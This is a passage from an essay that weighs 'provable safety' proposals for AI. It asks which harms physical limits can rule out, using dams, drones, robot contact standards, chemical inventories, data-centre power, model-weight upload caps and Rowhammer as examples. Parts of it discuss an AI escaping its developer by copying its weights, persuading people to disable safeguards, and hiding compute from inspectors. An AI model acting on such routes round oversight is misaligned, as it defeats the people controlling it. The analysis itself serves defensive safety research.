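An agent can also trigger large effects through other people. An online order for 30,000 litres of heating oil brings the buyer roughly 10¹² joules, almost none of it from the buyer's computer. A spoken sentence carries less than a thousandth of a joule of sound, but it can persuade an engineer to switch off an alarm. The engineer's body supplies the energy for that, and the engineer also has keys, passwords and the trust of colleagues. Some harms need no store of energy, such as changing one digit in a patient's record,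 which takes as little energy as correcting a spelling mistake.

### Does a guarantee need to predict the agent?

Supporters of provable safety reply that constraints can limit an agent's actions without predicting its choices. Tegmark and Omohundro want guardrails "that constrain what actions can occur", and don't propose to deduce an AI's choices from energy conservation. They want to lock down nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, to put the dangerous triggers out of reach.

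Young (2025) makes a related case for physical limits in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, a short account of research in progress. Young proposes hardware that limits an AI's speed, force and reach whatever its software does. The proposal is modeled on a circuit breaker, which trips when the current gets too high, regardless of any argument against it.

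The dam shows that this reply has force. Suppose the operators weld a steel stop into the gate so that it opens at most 10 centimetres. The gate is 5 metres wide, so the opening is at most half a square metre. If the water's surface is 45 metres above the gate, each kilogram that flows out can have gained at most 9.8 × 45 = 441 joules. Energy conservation then limits its speed to about 30 metres per second:

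½*v*² ≤ 441, so *v* ≤ 29.7 metres per second.

No more than 15 cubic metres of water can pass through the gate each second. If the river below can carry 20, nothing the AI sends to that gate can flood the town. The proof doesn't need to list the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, because every one of them opens the gate between 0 and 10 centimetres. A conservation law saves the engineer from modelling how water swirls through the gap. The message-counting argument shows that an energy limit can't select safe messages, but it doesn't rule out this kind of guarantee, because a device can make the differences between messages harmless.

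Without the steel stop, the same gate opens to 20 square metres and the same law permits about 600 cubic metres per second. The town's safety depends on the stop, the height of the water and the capacity of the river, all of which someone has to check and maintain. The objection is still right that conservation laws rarely separate harmful choices from harmless ones until people have built something that does. This refutes the natural-law reading of provable safety, on which the laws alone provide the guarantee. It doesn't refute the hardware reading, but it means the guarantee depends mostly on the hardware.

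Physical barriers also depend on someone knowing what to block. The operators welded the stop because everybody understands that dam gates are dangerous. But a series of ordinary-looking requests might crash a hospital's database through an undiscovered bug, and nobody builds a barrier against a trigger they don't know about. Limits on physical quantities don't prevent such cases by default. A robot arm that can't push harder than 50 newtons is much less likely to break a person's ribs, but it can still type a launch code, because pressing a key takes less than one newton. The circuit breaker responds only to current, so persuasion has no effect on it, but it also can't distinguish a kettle from a computer that is sending out blackmail. A 16-ampere household circuit at 230 volts could power about fifty of the 70-joule replies per second without tripping.

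Words are the hardest output to constrain because they take effect through human readers. One could restrict the AI to a list of 1,000 replies that people have read and approved. Each answer could then convey only about 10 bits, and a proof could cover every case. Such a system might work as a ticket machine, but it would be useless as a research assistant. Allowing free text requires defining which texts are harmful. Requiring a proof with each reply doesn't remove this difficulty, because the proof would depend on the same definition.

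Young argues that no such statement can be complete, because the information a specification captures about whether something is really harmful is always less than is needed to settle the question. This inequality adds little to its premise that harm depends on context no specification includes, but the premise is plausible. A rule can be safe without matching the concept of harm exactly if it forbids more than it needs to. It would then also forbid useful replies, and in open-ended conversation that loss may be very large.

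Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that persuasive bots shouldn't be able to manipulate media without proof that they are human. This would limit who can post, which is easier to specify than what a post may contain. It wouldn't stop a person from posting what an AI wrote for them, or from acting on it. The message that endangers the town may go to the maintenance crew instead of the dam's gate, with a convincing reason to cut out the steel stop.

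## Which safety properties do follow from physical limits?

The steel stop in the dam gate provides a guarantee, based on a law of nature, that holds whatever commands the gate receives. Engineers rely on similar guarantees in several other fields. Each depends on a physical law and on facts about the particular device, and some require many more facts than others.

### How high a drone can climb

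A 50-watt-hour battery holds 180,000 joules. Lifting a mass *m* by a height *h* takes *mgh* joules, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. If a 1-kilogram drone starts at rest on the ground, energy conservation therefore gives

*h* ≤ 180,000 / (1 × 9.8) ≈ 18,400 metres.

A better rotor can't raise this limit. Real drones stay far below it because they have to keep pushing air downwards to stay up. A drone that uses 150 watts to hover and at least 49 more to climb at 5 metres per second empties the battery after about 15 minutes, at a height of roughly 4.5 kilometres.

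The bound depends on knowing the battery's capacity and the drone's mass, and on the air supplying no energy. In 2018 an unpowered glider climbed above 22 kilometres over Argentina on air rising from the Andes. A 1-kilogram helium balloon can also pass 18 kilometres without a battery, because heavier air sinks to take its place. The drone's mass must also stay fixed, since a drone that drops its cargo halfway up needs less energy for the rest of the climb. Someone can check most of this by weighing the drone, reading the battery's label, and looking for gas bags and solar panels, but it is harder to guarantee that the drone won't meet rising air.

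In still air, energy conservation prevents this drone from hitting a research balloon at 20 kilometres, but not an airliner at 11 kilometres. A 25-watt-hour battery would lower the limit to 9.2 kilometres, which would protect the airliner at cruising altitude but not during landing.

The same law sets no limit on how far the drone can fly horizontally, because a body moving at a constant height and speed needs energy only to overcome resistance. The air limits the drone's range. If staying up and moving forward together take as much energy as pulling against a force of one third of the drone's weight, the range is three times the maximum height, or about 55 kilometres. For a slender fixed-wing drone with the same battery and mass, the force might be a twentieth of the weight, which gives 370 kilometres. To prove a limit on range, an engineer needs a model of drag, and a later design could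 make that model out of date.

### Robots that touch people

A moving robot arm also carries limited energy into a collision. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms carries about 0.3 joules at 0.25 metres per second and 20 joules at 2 metres per second. Whether 0.3 joules hurts anyone depends on the human body, so a guarantee against injury needs medical data as well as mechanics.

The current rules are in ISO 10218-2:2025, a standard for industrial robots from the International Organization for Standardization. It includes the unchanged contact limits from a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066 (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). Many of those limits come from measurements at the University of Mainz of how much slow pressure 100 healthy adults could take at 29 places on the body before it began to hurt. For contacts shorter than half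 a second, the specification allows at least twice the force.

To convert a force into a speed, engineers model the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot's, *m*<sub>R</sub>, the other is that of the body part, *m*<sub>H</sub>, and the spring is the tissue, with stiffness *k*. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, and at that moment both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum determines that speed, and conservation of energy then gives the energy in the tissue. If *F* is the largest acceptable force, the robot's speed *v* before the collision must satisfy

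½ × *m*<sub>R</sub>*m*<sub>H</sub>/(*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>) × *v*² ≤ *F*²/2*k*.

If a forearm can take 160 newtons and its tissue has a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, it can safely absorb 0.32 joules. If the forearm is trapped against a table, it absorbs all of the robot's energy, so a 10-kilogram robot arm may move at 0.25 metres per second. If the forearm is free, it recoils with an effective mass of 2 kilograms (the specification's figure) and absorbs only a sixth of the energy. The robot may then move at 0.62 metres per second, or about 1.2 with the doubled force limit for brief contacts.

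The specification lowers the permitted force for sustained contact but otherwise uses the same formula when a body part is trapped. For the trapped forearm, it would allow a speed of 0.62 metres per second instead of the correct 0.25. At that speed, the force would reach about 390 newtons. Zanella and colleagues recommend using an infinite human mass in the formula whenever a body part could be trapped.

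The formula also includes only the energy the arm has on contact. An arm moving at 1 centimetre per second carries 0.0005 joules, but if its motors can push with 1,000 newtons, it can crush a hand against the table. A speed limit therefore has to be combined with a limit on the motors' force, which doesn't follow from any conservation law.

The speed in the formula is the robot's speed relative to the person, so a person moving toward the robot adds energy to the collision. If someone swings a forearm at 1.5 metres per second into a robot arm approaching at 0.25, the force reaches about 450 newtons, even though the robot kept to its speed limit.

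The injury data have gaps as well. Pain usually begins well before injury, so limits based on pain are cautious, but an amount of energy that is harmless from a foam ball can drive a needle into the skin. The listed force limits assume a contact area of at most one square centimetre, and a blade held by a robot touches a much smaller area. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and ISO (2025) excludes workplaces that are open to the public. The robot's own mass is also uncertain, because the specification estimates it as half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, which is often too cautious but is too low in some positions. Under the 2025 standard, a robot can no longer be certified as collaborative by itself, and the whole application has to be certified, including the tool, the table and the task.

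### Contact with unknown surroundings

The collision formula requires data about whatever the robot hits. *Passivity-based control* requires much less, because it is designed to keep contact stable whether the robot touches foam, wood or steel. A system is *passive* if it never gives out more energy than it started with plus what it has received. Let *S* be the energy stored in the robot and its controller, which is never negative, *F* the force of the surroundings on the robot and *v* the speed of the contact point in the direction of that force. The robot is passive if at every time *t*

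*S*(*t*) − *S*(0) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ *F v* dt.

The right-hand side is the energy the surroundings have supplied so far. Many robots satisfy this inequality because their controllers make the motors act like a spring and a damper. The motors of a 10-kilogram arm can pull it towards its target with a force *kx*, where *x* is the distance from the target, and slow it with a force *bv*. The arm then moves according to 10*a* = −*kx* − *bv* + *F*, and its stored energy is *S* = ½ × 10*v*² + ½*kx*². This energy changes at the rate *Fv* − *bv*², which is never more than *Fv*, so the arm is passive.

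Suppose the arm now presses on a table. The table pushes back with an equal force and the two surfaces move together, so every joule that leaves the arm through the contact enters the table. If the table is passive too, it satisfies the same inequality with the sign of the force reversed. Adding the two inequalities cancels the right-hand sides and leaves

*S*<sub>arm</sub>(*t*) + *S*<sub>table</sub>(*t*) ≤ *S*<sub>arm</sub>(0) + *S*<sub>table</sub>(0).

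The total stored energy can't grow, so the arm can't bounce harder and harder against the table. The proof doesn't depend on the table's stiffness, so it also covers any wall, cushion or door that has no energy source of its own. This broad guarantee rests on one inequality, which has to be true of the real arm, including its gears and any delay in its computer.

Passivity doesn't limit how much energy the system starts with. A 10-kilogram arm with 100 joules stored in its virtual spring is passive and can still hit someone at 4.5 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues call the belief that passivity means safety a common misconception.

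To set a limit, engineers use an *energy tank*, a software record of how much energy the controller may still put into the robot. The software subtracts every joule the controller puts in and blocks the controller's action when the tank is empty. Some versions also add back energy lost to damping. Without such refills, a tank that starts with 0.3 joules keeps the 10-kilogram arm below about 0.25 metres per second, if the arm starts at rest, moves horizontally and gets no energy from anything else. But as *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) points out, the controller's commands pass through unchanged while any energy remains in the tank. A robot whose tank starts with far too much energy is therefore provably passive but can still hurt someone.

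Zanella and colleagues trained a neural network controller by trial and error. It learned to complete its task within the energy limit set by its tank, and the limit also applied during training. This is encouraging for provable safety because the limit doesn't depend on what the network learned. Engineers still have to estimate how much energy the task needs, and if they set the tank too low, the controller stops before it finishes.

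A person who pushes back isn't passive, because muscles supply energy. If someone pushes the arm with 50 newtons over 20 centimetres, the arm gains up to 10 joules. The inequality still holds, because its right-hand side grows by the same amount, but the arm can now hit a bystander at 1.4 metres per second. Someone who pushes in time with the arm's swing can add energy repeatedly, as the motor did to the mass on the spring. The controller can also add energy. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) describes how a robot that meets an obstacle pushes harder to get back on its path, which may make the system's energy grow without limit.

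One remedy is to include the energy of a push in the tank's total, so that the push can't carry the robot over its limit. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) also sets a different energy limit for each part of a person's body that the robot might hit. These methods need sensors that detect the push and motors that can absorb the energy quickly enough. Newer controllers also limit power, because a robot that releases a permitted amount of energy all at once can still make a sudden, dangerous movement.

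### Keeping less in the tank

A chemical plant can't release more of a substance than it holds plus what it receives and produces during the leak. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, based his lecture "What you don't have, can't leak" on this fact. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) credits him with the first full statement of *inherently safer* design, which removes a hazard instead of adding equipment to control it.

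Kletz was writing three years after an explosion destroyed a cyclohexane plant at Flixborough in England. A badly engineered bypass pipe was the main cause, but Murphy and Ackroyd point out in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held a smaller amount of flammable liquid. In December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid that evaporates easily, leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The leak killed at least 3,000 people and permanently damaged the health of more than 100,000, according to NSPE, a US society of professional engineers. The plant used the chemical only in an intermediate step and didn't need to store it. If it had used the chemical as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, compared with a hundred tons from a tank, according to an estimate on Chemical Processing's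 *Fast Facts Podcast*.

Conservation of mass also limits how much air a leak can poison at any one time. If air becomes dangerous at a concentration *c*, a mass *M* of gas can make at most *M*/*c* cubic metres dangerous. Suppose *c* is 10 milligrams per cubic metre and the gas, which is heavier than air, stays in a layer 10 metres deep. Five kilograms can then endanger at most 5 hectares at once, and 100 tonnes at most 1,000 square kilometres. A real cloud would cover less, because parts of it would be far more concentrated than *c*. The calculation doesn't require a model of the wind, but deciding which area to evacuate does. A drifting cloud can also endanger different places one after another.

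The amount that can escape also depends on what feeds the pipe. If a pump supplies half a kilogram per second and nobody stops it, 300 kilograms escape in ten minutes. The guarantee then also depends on a valve or an operator to stop the flow. The National Research Council classifies safety measures as inherent, passive, active and procedural, and a valve that has to close is an active one. Methyl isocyanate is commonly made from phosgene, which is also a poison gas, so the stock of phosgene needs the same calculation.

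A limit on how much of a chemical a plant holds or can make is unusually hard for a clever opponent to defeat. An AI that controlled every valve and alarm in the plant could not release 100 tonnes of the chemical if the plant held only 5 kilograms and the raw materials to make 50 more. It would first need someone to deliver more raw materials, and a delivery that large is easy to notice.

### How fast a stolen model can leave

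The file that thieves would want from an AI company contains the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training. An AI trying to escape its developer's control might want to copy the same file. If the file is one terabyte and the only connection to the outside carries one megabyte per second, then copying it takes

10¹² bytes / 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

By information theory, no coding scheme can beat this limit if the file can't be compressed. If *n* bits have left the building, the thief has received one of at most 2ⁿ possible messages, and these messages can produce at most 2ⁿ different files. If the weights look like *b* random bits, the chance that the thief has the right file is at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵇ. After 11 days about 400 billion bits are still missing, so the chance is at most about 1 in 2 to the power of 400 billion.

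But weights aren't random, and a thief doesn't need an exact copy. Developers routinely round weights from 16 bits to 4, often with only a modest loss of quality. The file would then be 250 gigabytes and could leave in 2.9 days. A proof that the exact file hasn't left therefore doesn't rule out the theft of a smaller, usable copy, and nobody has proved how small a usable copy can be.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes caps of this kind for the servers that run a company's models. It argues that the caps are relatively simple to enforce and would work even if attackers had completely taken over the servers. But a popular service has to send out a lot of data. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day, which is roughly 600 gigabytes of plain text. A cap high enough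 for that traffic would let one terabyte out in less than two days, though no customer would get a reply during that time. A thief who used only 1 percent of the traffic, to avoid notice, would need about five and a half months. Redwood Research similarly argues that having to control a substantial fraction of the traffic might itself be a serious obstacle.

The calculation also assumes that data can leave only over the link. Someone who carries a one-terabyte disk out of the building in five minutes moves more than 3 gigabytes per second, over 3,000 times the link's rate.

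Caps on data transfer protect only large secrets. RAND warns that the ideas behind a model, unlike its weights, can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen. A one-page description of a training method passes through the one-megabyte-per-second link in about 3 milliseconds, and the forged order to a chemical supplier takes 1 millisecond.

### How much computing a power limit allows

A limit on a data centre's power also limits how much it can compute. Landauer's limit is too loose to be useful here, so the calculation has to use the efficiency of the actual chips.

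Suppose a treaty limits a data centre to 10 megawatts and no chip in it performs more than 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, Epoch AI's figure for the H100 at 16 bits. The data centre can then perform at most 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size would take this data centre at least 82 days, so inspectors who visited every 80 days could be sure that none had started and finished between visits.

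The bound holds only while the assumption about the chips is true. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that efficiency improves by roughly 40 percent a year, so chips two years newer could finish in about 42 days. The treaty would also have to define an operation, because Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers with its general-purpose circuits and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers with its specialised ones.

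Inspectors may also want to check that a data centre did the work its operator declared and nothing else. If the operator is honest, energy use corresponds fairly well to computation. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) uses the number of operations to predict the power drawn during training, with an average error of 11.5 percent. Estimating computation from power is harder when the operator may be cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers multiplying a chip's power draw by its efficiency, but notes that efficiency depends in a complicated way on the power draw and other conditions.

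*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation an operator could hide from an inspector who measures energy use. Suppose an operator declares 10¹⁸ operations of a kind that can use from 0.6 to 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each. If the meter shows a million joules, the inspector has to accept the declaration, because honest work might have used that much. But the operator can do the declared work at 0.6 picojoules per operation and have 400,000 joules left. If hidden operations can use as little as 0.4 picojoules each, that is enough for another 10¹⁸ of them. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

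Kimpson and colleagues measured the real ranges on A100 chips. In the worst case, meter readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure is above 1 because hidden work can use a faster format. It is also pessimistic, since it assumes a cheat can reach the best end of every measured range at once. But a schedule designed to match the expected energy still hid work equal to at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The worst case fell to 0.059 when the inspector had much more than a meter, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions. All these figures assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran.

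A power meter may be better at detecting what kind of work a data centre is doing. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm. In tests on simulated data, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective disguise in the paper hid up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, disguised training took 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. Power monitoring can therefore make cheating expensive, but its evidence is statistical and doesn't provide a guarantee like the 83 days.

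Neither method covers an unmetered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, unless somebody hides them. At full speed, that many H100s would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than four months. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten also calculate that on the order of a million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced remain unaccounted for.

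A chip's location is easier to bound than its computation. If a trusted server sends a chip a message and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light can travel no farther than that and back in that time. A slow network can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. The check works only if the reply comes from that chip, so the chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, developers have demonstrated the method with H100 chips.

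### When a physical limit is enough

Most of these guarantees have the same form. The harm requires at least an amount *Q* of something, such as joules, kilograms, bits or operations. Somebody can measure the amount *Q*₀ that is already available and limit the rate *R* at which more can arrive. Until the time

*T* = (*Q* − *Q*₀)/*R*

the harm can't happen. For the stolen weights, *T* is 11.6 days. For the drone in still air, *R* is zero, so it never reaches 20 kilometres. If somebody glues a 10-watt solar panel to it, the drone needs 196,000 joules to reach that height and already has 180,000, so the guarantee expires after 27 minutes.

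Physical limits can rule out a harm when the harm requires a measurable amount of some resource, people can monitor everything that crosses the system's boundary, and the resource has no other supply. A leaked idea doesn't meet the first condition because it is too small to measure. Hidden data centres don't meet the second because nobody is monitoring their boundaries. A robot that someone is pushing doesn't meet the third because the person's muscles also supply energy.

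Physical limits help much more with controlling nuclear weapons than dangerous pathogens, the two things Tegmark and Omohundro most urgently want to control. A nuclear explosive needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, and producing plutonium takes a reactor. Inspectors can therefore weigh what exists and watch the few places that could make more. A dangerous dose of a virus can weigh less than a microgram, and every person it infects produces more of it.

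## How far does the certainty of physical laws carry over to real machines?

Weighing plutonium or capping a data link takes very little physics. A proof about a lock, a chip or a DNA synthesizer takes much more, because it must also describe how steel bends and how electrons move through silicon. Dickson objected that the sciences have no complete set of rules for such things. Omohundro, drawing on an argument by the physicist Sean Carroll, answered that we do have one for fundamental physics.

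### What known physics covers

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), Carroll argues that the "Core Theory" completely describes the physics underlying everyday life. The Core Theory combines Einstein's theory of gravity with the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and every force between them except gravity. Carroll counts conditions as everyday if gravity is far weaker than near a black hole and particles interact at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10 electronvolts.

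Physicists may well discover more particles, so Carroll has to show that undiscovered ones don't matter here. A heavy particle can only carry a force over a very short distance. If its mass is equivalent to 10¹¹ electronvolts, the force reaches about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, a fifty-millionth of the width of an atom. The particle's effect on a process is typically proportional to the square of the process's energy divided by the particle's mass-energy. A chemical bond involves about 10 electronvolts, so the effect is about (10/10¹¹)², or one part in 10²⁰.

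A light particle could carry a force much further than a heavy one. But in quantum field theory, an interaction that lets a particle push on electrons also lets colliding electrons and positrons produce that particle. If a light particle pushed on atoms hard enough to matter, accelerators or laboratory tests of forces would have revealed it. Any undiscovered particles must therefore be too heavy or interact too weakly to matter here. This reasoning assumes quantum field theory, which physicists have tested extremely well.

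One commenter under Dickson's essay objected that conditions outside this range are not so exotic, because cosmic rays reach us every day. Omohundro replied that most cosmic rays have between 10⁶ and 10⁹ electronvolts. The most energetic one he mentioned was detected in 1991 and had 3.2 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, or about 51 joules, roughly the energy of a 5-kilogram weight dropped from a metre. An adversary would find it extremely hard to make such particles, since even the Large Hadron Collider needs a 27-kilometre ring of magnets to reach 1.3 × 10¹³ electronvolts. Omohundro therefore wants to use known physics to bound the time and energy an AI would need to leave the range where known physics holds. This is a sensible resource limit, because a particle accelerator of that size would be hard to hide.

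Carroll claims only that "one particular level in one limited regime is now understood", and he denies that physics is nearly finished. He also doesn't claim that anyone can calculate what the Core Theory implies for a bridge or a virus. This matters because a programmer's model of a computer usually leaves out some events that known physics covers completely. For example, cosmic rays produce particles in the atmosphere that occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory.

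### Does the freezing of water follow from fundamental theory?

The commenter who raised cosmic rays offered to bet, at high odds, that some common experience depends on physics we don't yet understand. They argued that nobody can calculate what the Standard Model predicts about turbulence or manufacturing, so nobody would notice if those predictions were wrong. Newton's theory of gravity had small errors that looked like noise until relativity explained them.

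That historical example is weaker than it sounds. In 1859, more than fifty years before Einstein's theory, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Omohundro offered a more recent case, in which measurements of the proton's radius disagreed by about 4 percent and physicists published hundreds of papers on the discrepancy, which now seems resolved. But orbits and protons are simple enough to calculate precisely, and the sceptic's point still holds for turbulence.

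Another commenter defended Carroll with the example of freezing water. Simulate water from the Standard Model on an impossibly powerful computer, with no approximations and nothing adjusted to fit, and in this commenter's view the result would be the measured freezing point. Real physicists have to simplify, but the defender argued that they know what each simplification leaves out:

- The weak nuclear force causes certain radioactive decays, which don't affect freezing.
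- Quarks bind into protons and neutrons, and these into nuclei. Nobody can yet simulate an oxygen nucleus, with its 16 protons and neutrons, directly from quarks, so physicists use an approximate theory of nuclei.
- The remaining ingredients are nuclei, electrons and light. Two very different measurements of the strength of their interaction agree to one part in 10⁸, like measuring the distance from Boston to San Francisco twice and getting the same answer to within 4 centimetres.

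An engineer can leave gravity between water molecules out of a calculation and easily show how little that changes the result. Two neighbouring molecules attract each other gravitationally with an energy of about 2 × 10⁻⁵² joules, and the chemical attraction between them is about 10³² times stronger. Gravity adds up in large bodies, but even in a litre of water its total energy is less than a billionth of a joule, while melting a litre of ice takes more than 300,000 joules.

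The sceptic replied that most simplifications are nothing like this. Physicists make one set of assumptions for optical fibres, another for friction and another for semiconductors. Engineers usually measure how a material behaves and model it from the measurements, which often gives smaller errors than deriving its behaviour from fundamental physics. They also overbuild to allow for effects they can't model well. The sceptic said that someone who knew only quantum field theory would have no idea how water freezes under pressure, or that it forms a crystal called ice VII.

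Research on water supports parts of both positions. Chemistry World's *Machine learning shows how van der Waals forces help explain watery wonders* reports that Tobias Morawietz and colleagues in Vienna and Bochum used machine learning to speed up simulations of water molecules. They believe they were the first to calculate ice's melting point accurately from quantum mechanics. Their results depended on including van der Waals forces, weak attractions between molecules that many common approximations to quantum mechanics leave out. The choice of approximation matters a great deal, since SCAN, another respected one, predicts a melting point tens of degrees too high.

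The Core Theory may be exactly right about water while the best available calculation gets the freezing point wrong. Melting a mole of ice, 18 grams, takes 6,010 joules at 273 kelvin, so the balance between ice and liquid water shifts by only 6,010/273 = 22 joules per mole for each degree. Separating the molecules of the ice completely takes about 51,000 joules per mole. An error of one part in 2,300 of that energy in the calculated difference between ice and water therefore moves the melting point by a degree. Chemists traditionally call a calculation accurate if its error is at most 4,184 joules per mole, which would move the melting point by 190 degrees if the error affected only the ice. Errors in the two phases largely cancel, but nobody has proved how completely.

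The sceptic's own example now includes a successful prediction. CFM's *Plastic Ice VII* describes the first experimental evidence, published in 2025, of a form of ice VII whose molecules rotate while keeping their places in the crystal. Physicists had predicted this form long before. The early predictions came from simple models of the water molecule adjusted to fit measurements of ordinary water, so they support the sceptic's view of how physicists work as much as the defender's.

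Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Korean researchers squeezed water in a diamond device to a pressure at which its most stable form is ice VI. The water instead turned into a previously unknown form, ice XXI, and then into ice VII. The article also describes a simulation that predicts two more forms nobody has found. Knowing which state had the lowest energy wasn't enough to predict which states the water would pass through, and safety proofs often require that kind of prediction.

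The defender also had to answer the suspicion that researchers adjust their approximations until the answer comes out right. For decades, the standard method gave too low a value for the energy needed to free an electron in a semiconductor. Researchers knew this and kept reporting the wrong numbers, which is good evidence that they weren't secretly fitting them. For engineering, though, the error is enormous. In silicon the true value is about 1.1 electronvolts, and common versions of the method give about 0.6. The number of free electrons in pure silicon at room temperature depends exponentially on this energy, so the calculation predicts roughly 15,000 times too many, and chip designers use the measured value instead.

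The defender is probably right that the Core Theory is true of water, but the sceptic is right that people can't derive water's behavior from it. Only the second point affects a safety proof, and the two hardly disagreed about it. The sceptic expected the gap between levels to be "the death of anything like formal verification", and the defender answered, "I probably agree about formal verification." Because nobody can carry out the derivation, a proof has to include the measured behavior of steel or silicon as an additional axiom, and that axiom can be wrong even if the Core Theory isn't.

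Omohundro accepts this for some steps. He names molecular chaos, the assumption that the velocities of two gas molecules are unrelated before they collide. The usual theory of gases relies on it, and he thinks physicists have excellent evidence for it but no general formal justification. In 2025, the mathematicians Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma announced a derivation of fluid equations from colliding hard spheres, for very thin gases. Omohundro would add such assumptions as axioms, as cryptographers do with the unproved belief that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. He concedes that this is risky if a powerful AI could control matter well enough to make an axiom false, though he thinks that unlikely. He would also like to estimate precisely how likely each axiom is to be false, but says the philosophical groundwork for doing so is missing.

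Later that August, Omohundro (2024) asked a mailing list what he should explain in a document on the subject, in a post titled *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig raised much the same doubt as Dickson, that a proof covers only a formal model, and suggested planning for the worst case whenever probabilities are doubtful. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that whoever offers a proof must also convince him that its world model matches reality closely enough, so the proof has only moved the problem.

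### From electrons to logic in a computer chip

Computer chips are the strongest example for Omohundro's side. Billions of parts work together almost without error, and nobody calculates the motion of electrons to write a program. Engineers manage this with layers of models, each relying on the one below.

| Level | What the model describes | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | How easily electrons move | Measured properties of the material |
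| Transistor | Current at each voltage | Size, temperature and purity within set limits |
| Logic gate | 0s and 1s | Voltages that settle clearly high or low in time |
| Memory | Values stored at addresses | A stored value that stays put until a program changes it |
| Program | Instructions | Gates and memory that work as specified |

The step from voltages to logic shows how well the certainty of physical laws can carry over to real machines. Suppose a chip runs at 1 volt, and its gates treat anything below 0.3 volts as a 0 and anything above 0.7 as a 1. Given any input in either range, a gate outputs less than 0.05 volts or more than 0.95. The next gate still gets the right value if something disturbs the signal by up to 0.25 volts. Each gate restores a clean signal, so small errors don't build up across a billion gates.

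The random motion of electrons makes the voltage on a wire fluctuate by about √(*kT*/*C*), where *C* is the wire's capacitance, its capacity to hold charge. For a capacitance of 10⁻¹⁵ farads at room temperature, this is 2 thousandths of a volt. The margin above is 125 times larger, so heat alone would not flip such a signal in the lifetime of the universe. A proof about 0s and 1s still relies on an approximation, but heat is very unlikely to make that approximation fail.

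Formal proof works well at the logic level. Chip makers began paying for it in earnest after the 1994 discovery that Intel's Pentium processor made errors in division. In a 2023 paper, engineers reported that software had proved a high-precision division circuit correct in seven and a half hours. Such a proof covers all possible inputs, far more than anyone could test. But it applies only to the circuit diagram, which omits some electrical properties of the manufactured chip.

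Physical laws don't determine the level of detail at which an engineer should model a machine. In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. In a discussion of this case with Omohundro, a commenter pointed out that proving the ship keeps its power would be trivial from a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, and impossible from basic physics. Omohundro answered that engineers can't prevent every physical failure, but can bound how likely failures are and limit the damage. That is a good answer for accidents, but an attacker may look for exactly the effect that the chosen level leaves out.

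### Rowhammer

A computer's main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. A 0 and a 1 differ by only tens of thousands of electrons. The charge leaks away, so the chip reads and rewrites every row at least once every 32 or 64 milliseconds, depending on its type. Programs rely on a simple model in which an address keeps its value until something writes to it.

That assumption is false for many chips. Their memory cells sit so close together that heavy use of one row makes cells in nearby rows lose charge faster, and a bit can flip before the chip refreshes it. Engineers call this fault *Rowhammer*. The laws of electromagnetism allow for this disturbance, but the digital model leaves it out. A proof that one program can't alter another's data remains valid, but its premise about the device is false on these chips. Attackers can use the fault to get around a computer's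 protections and extract secret keys.

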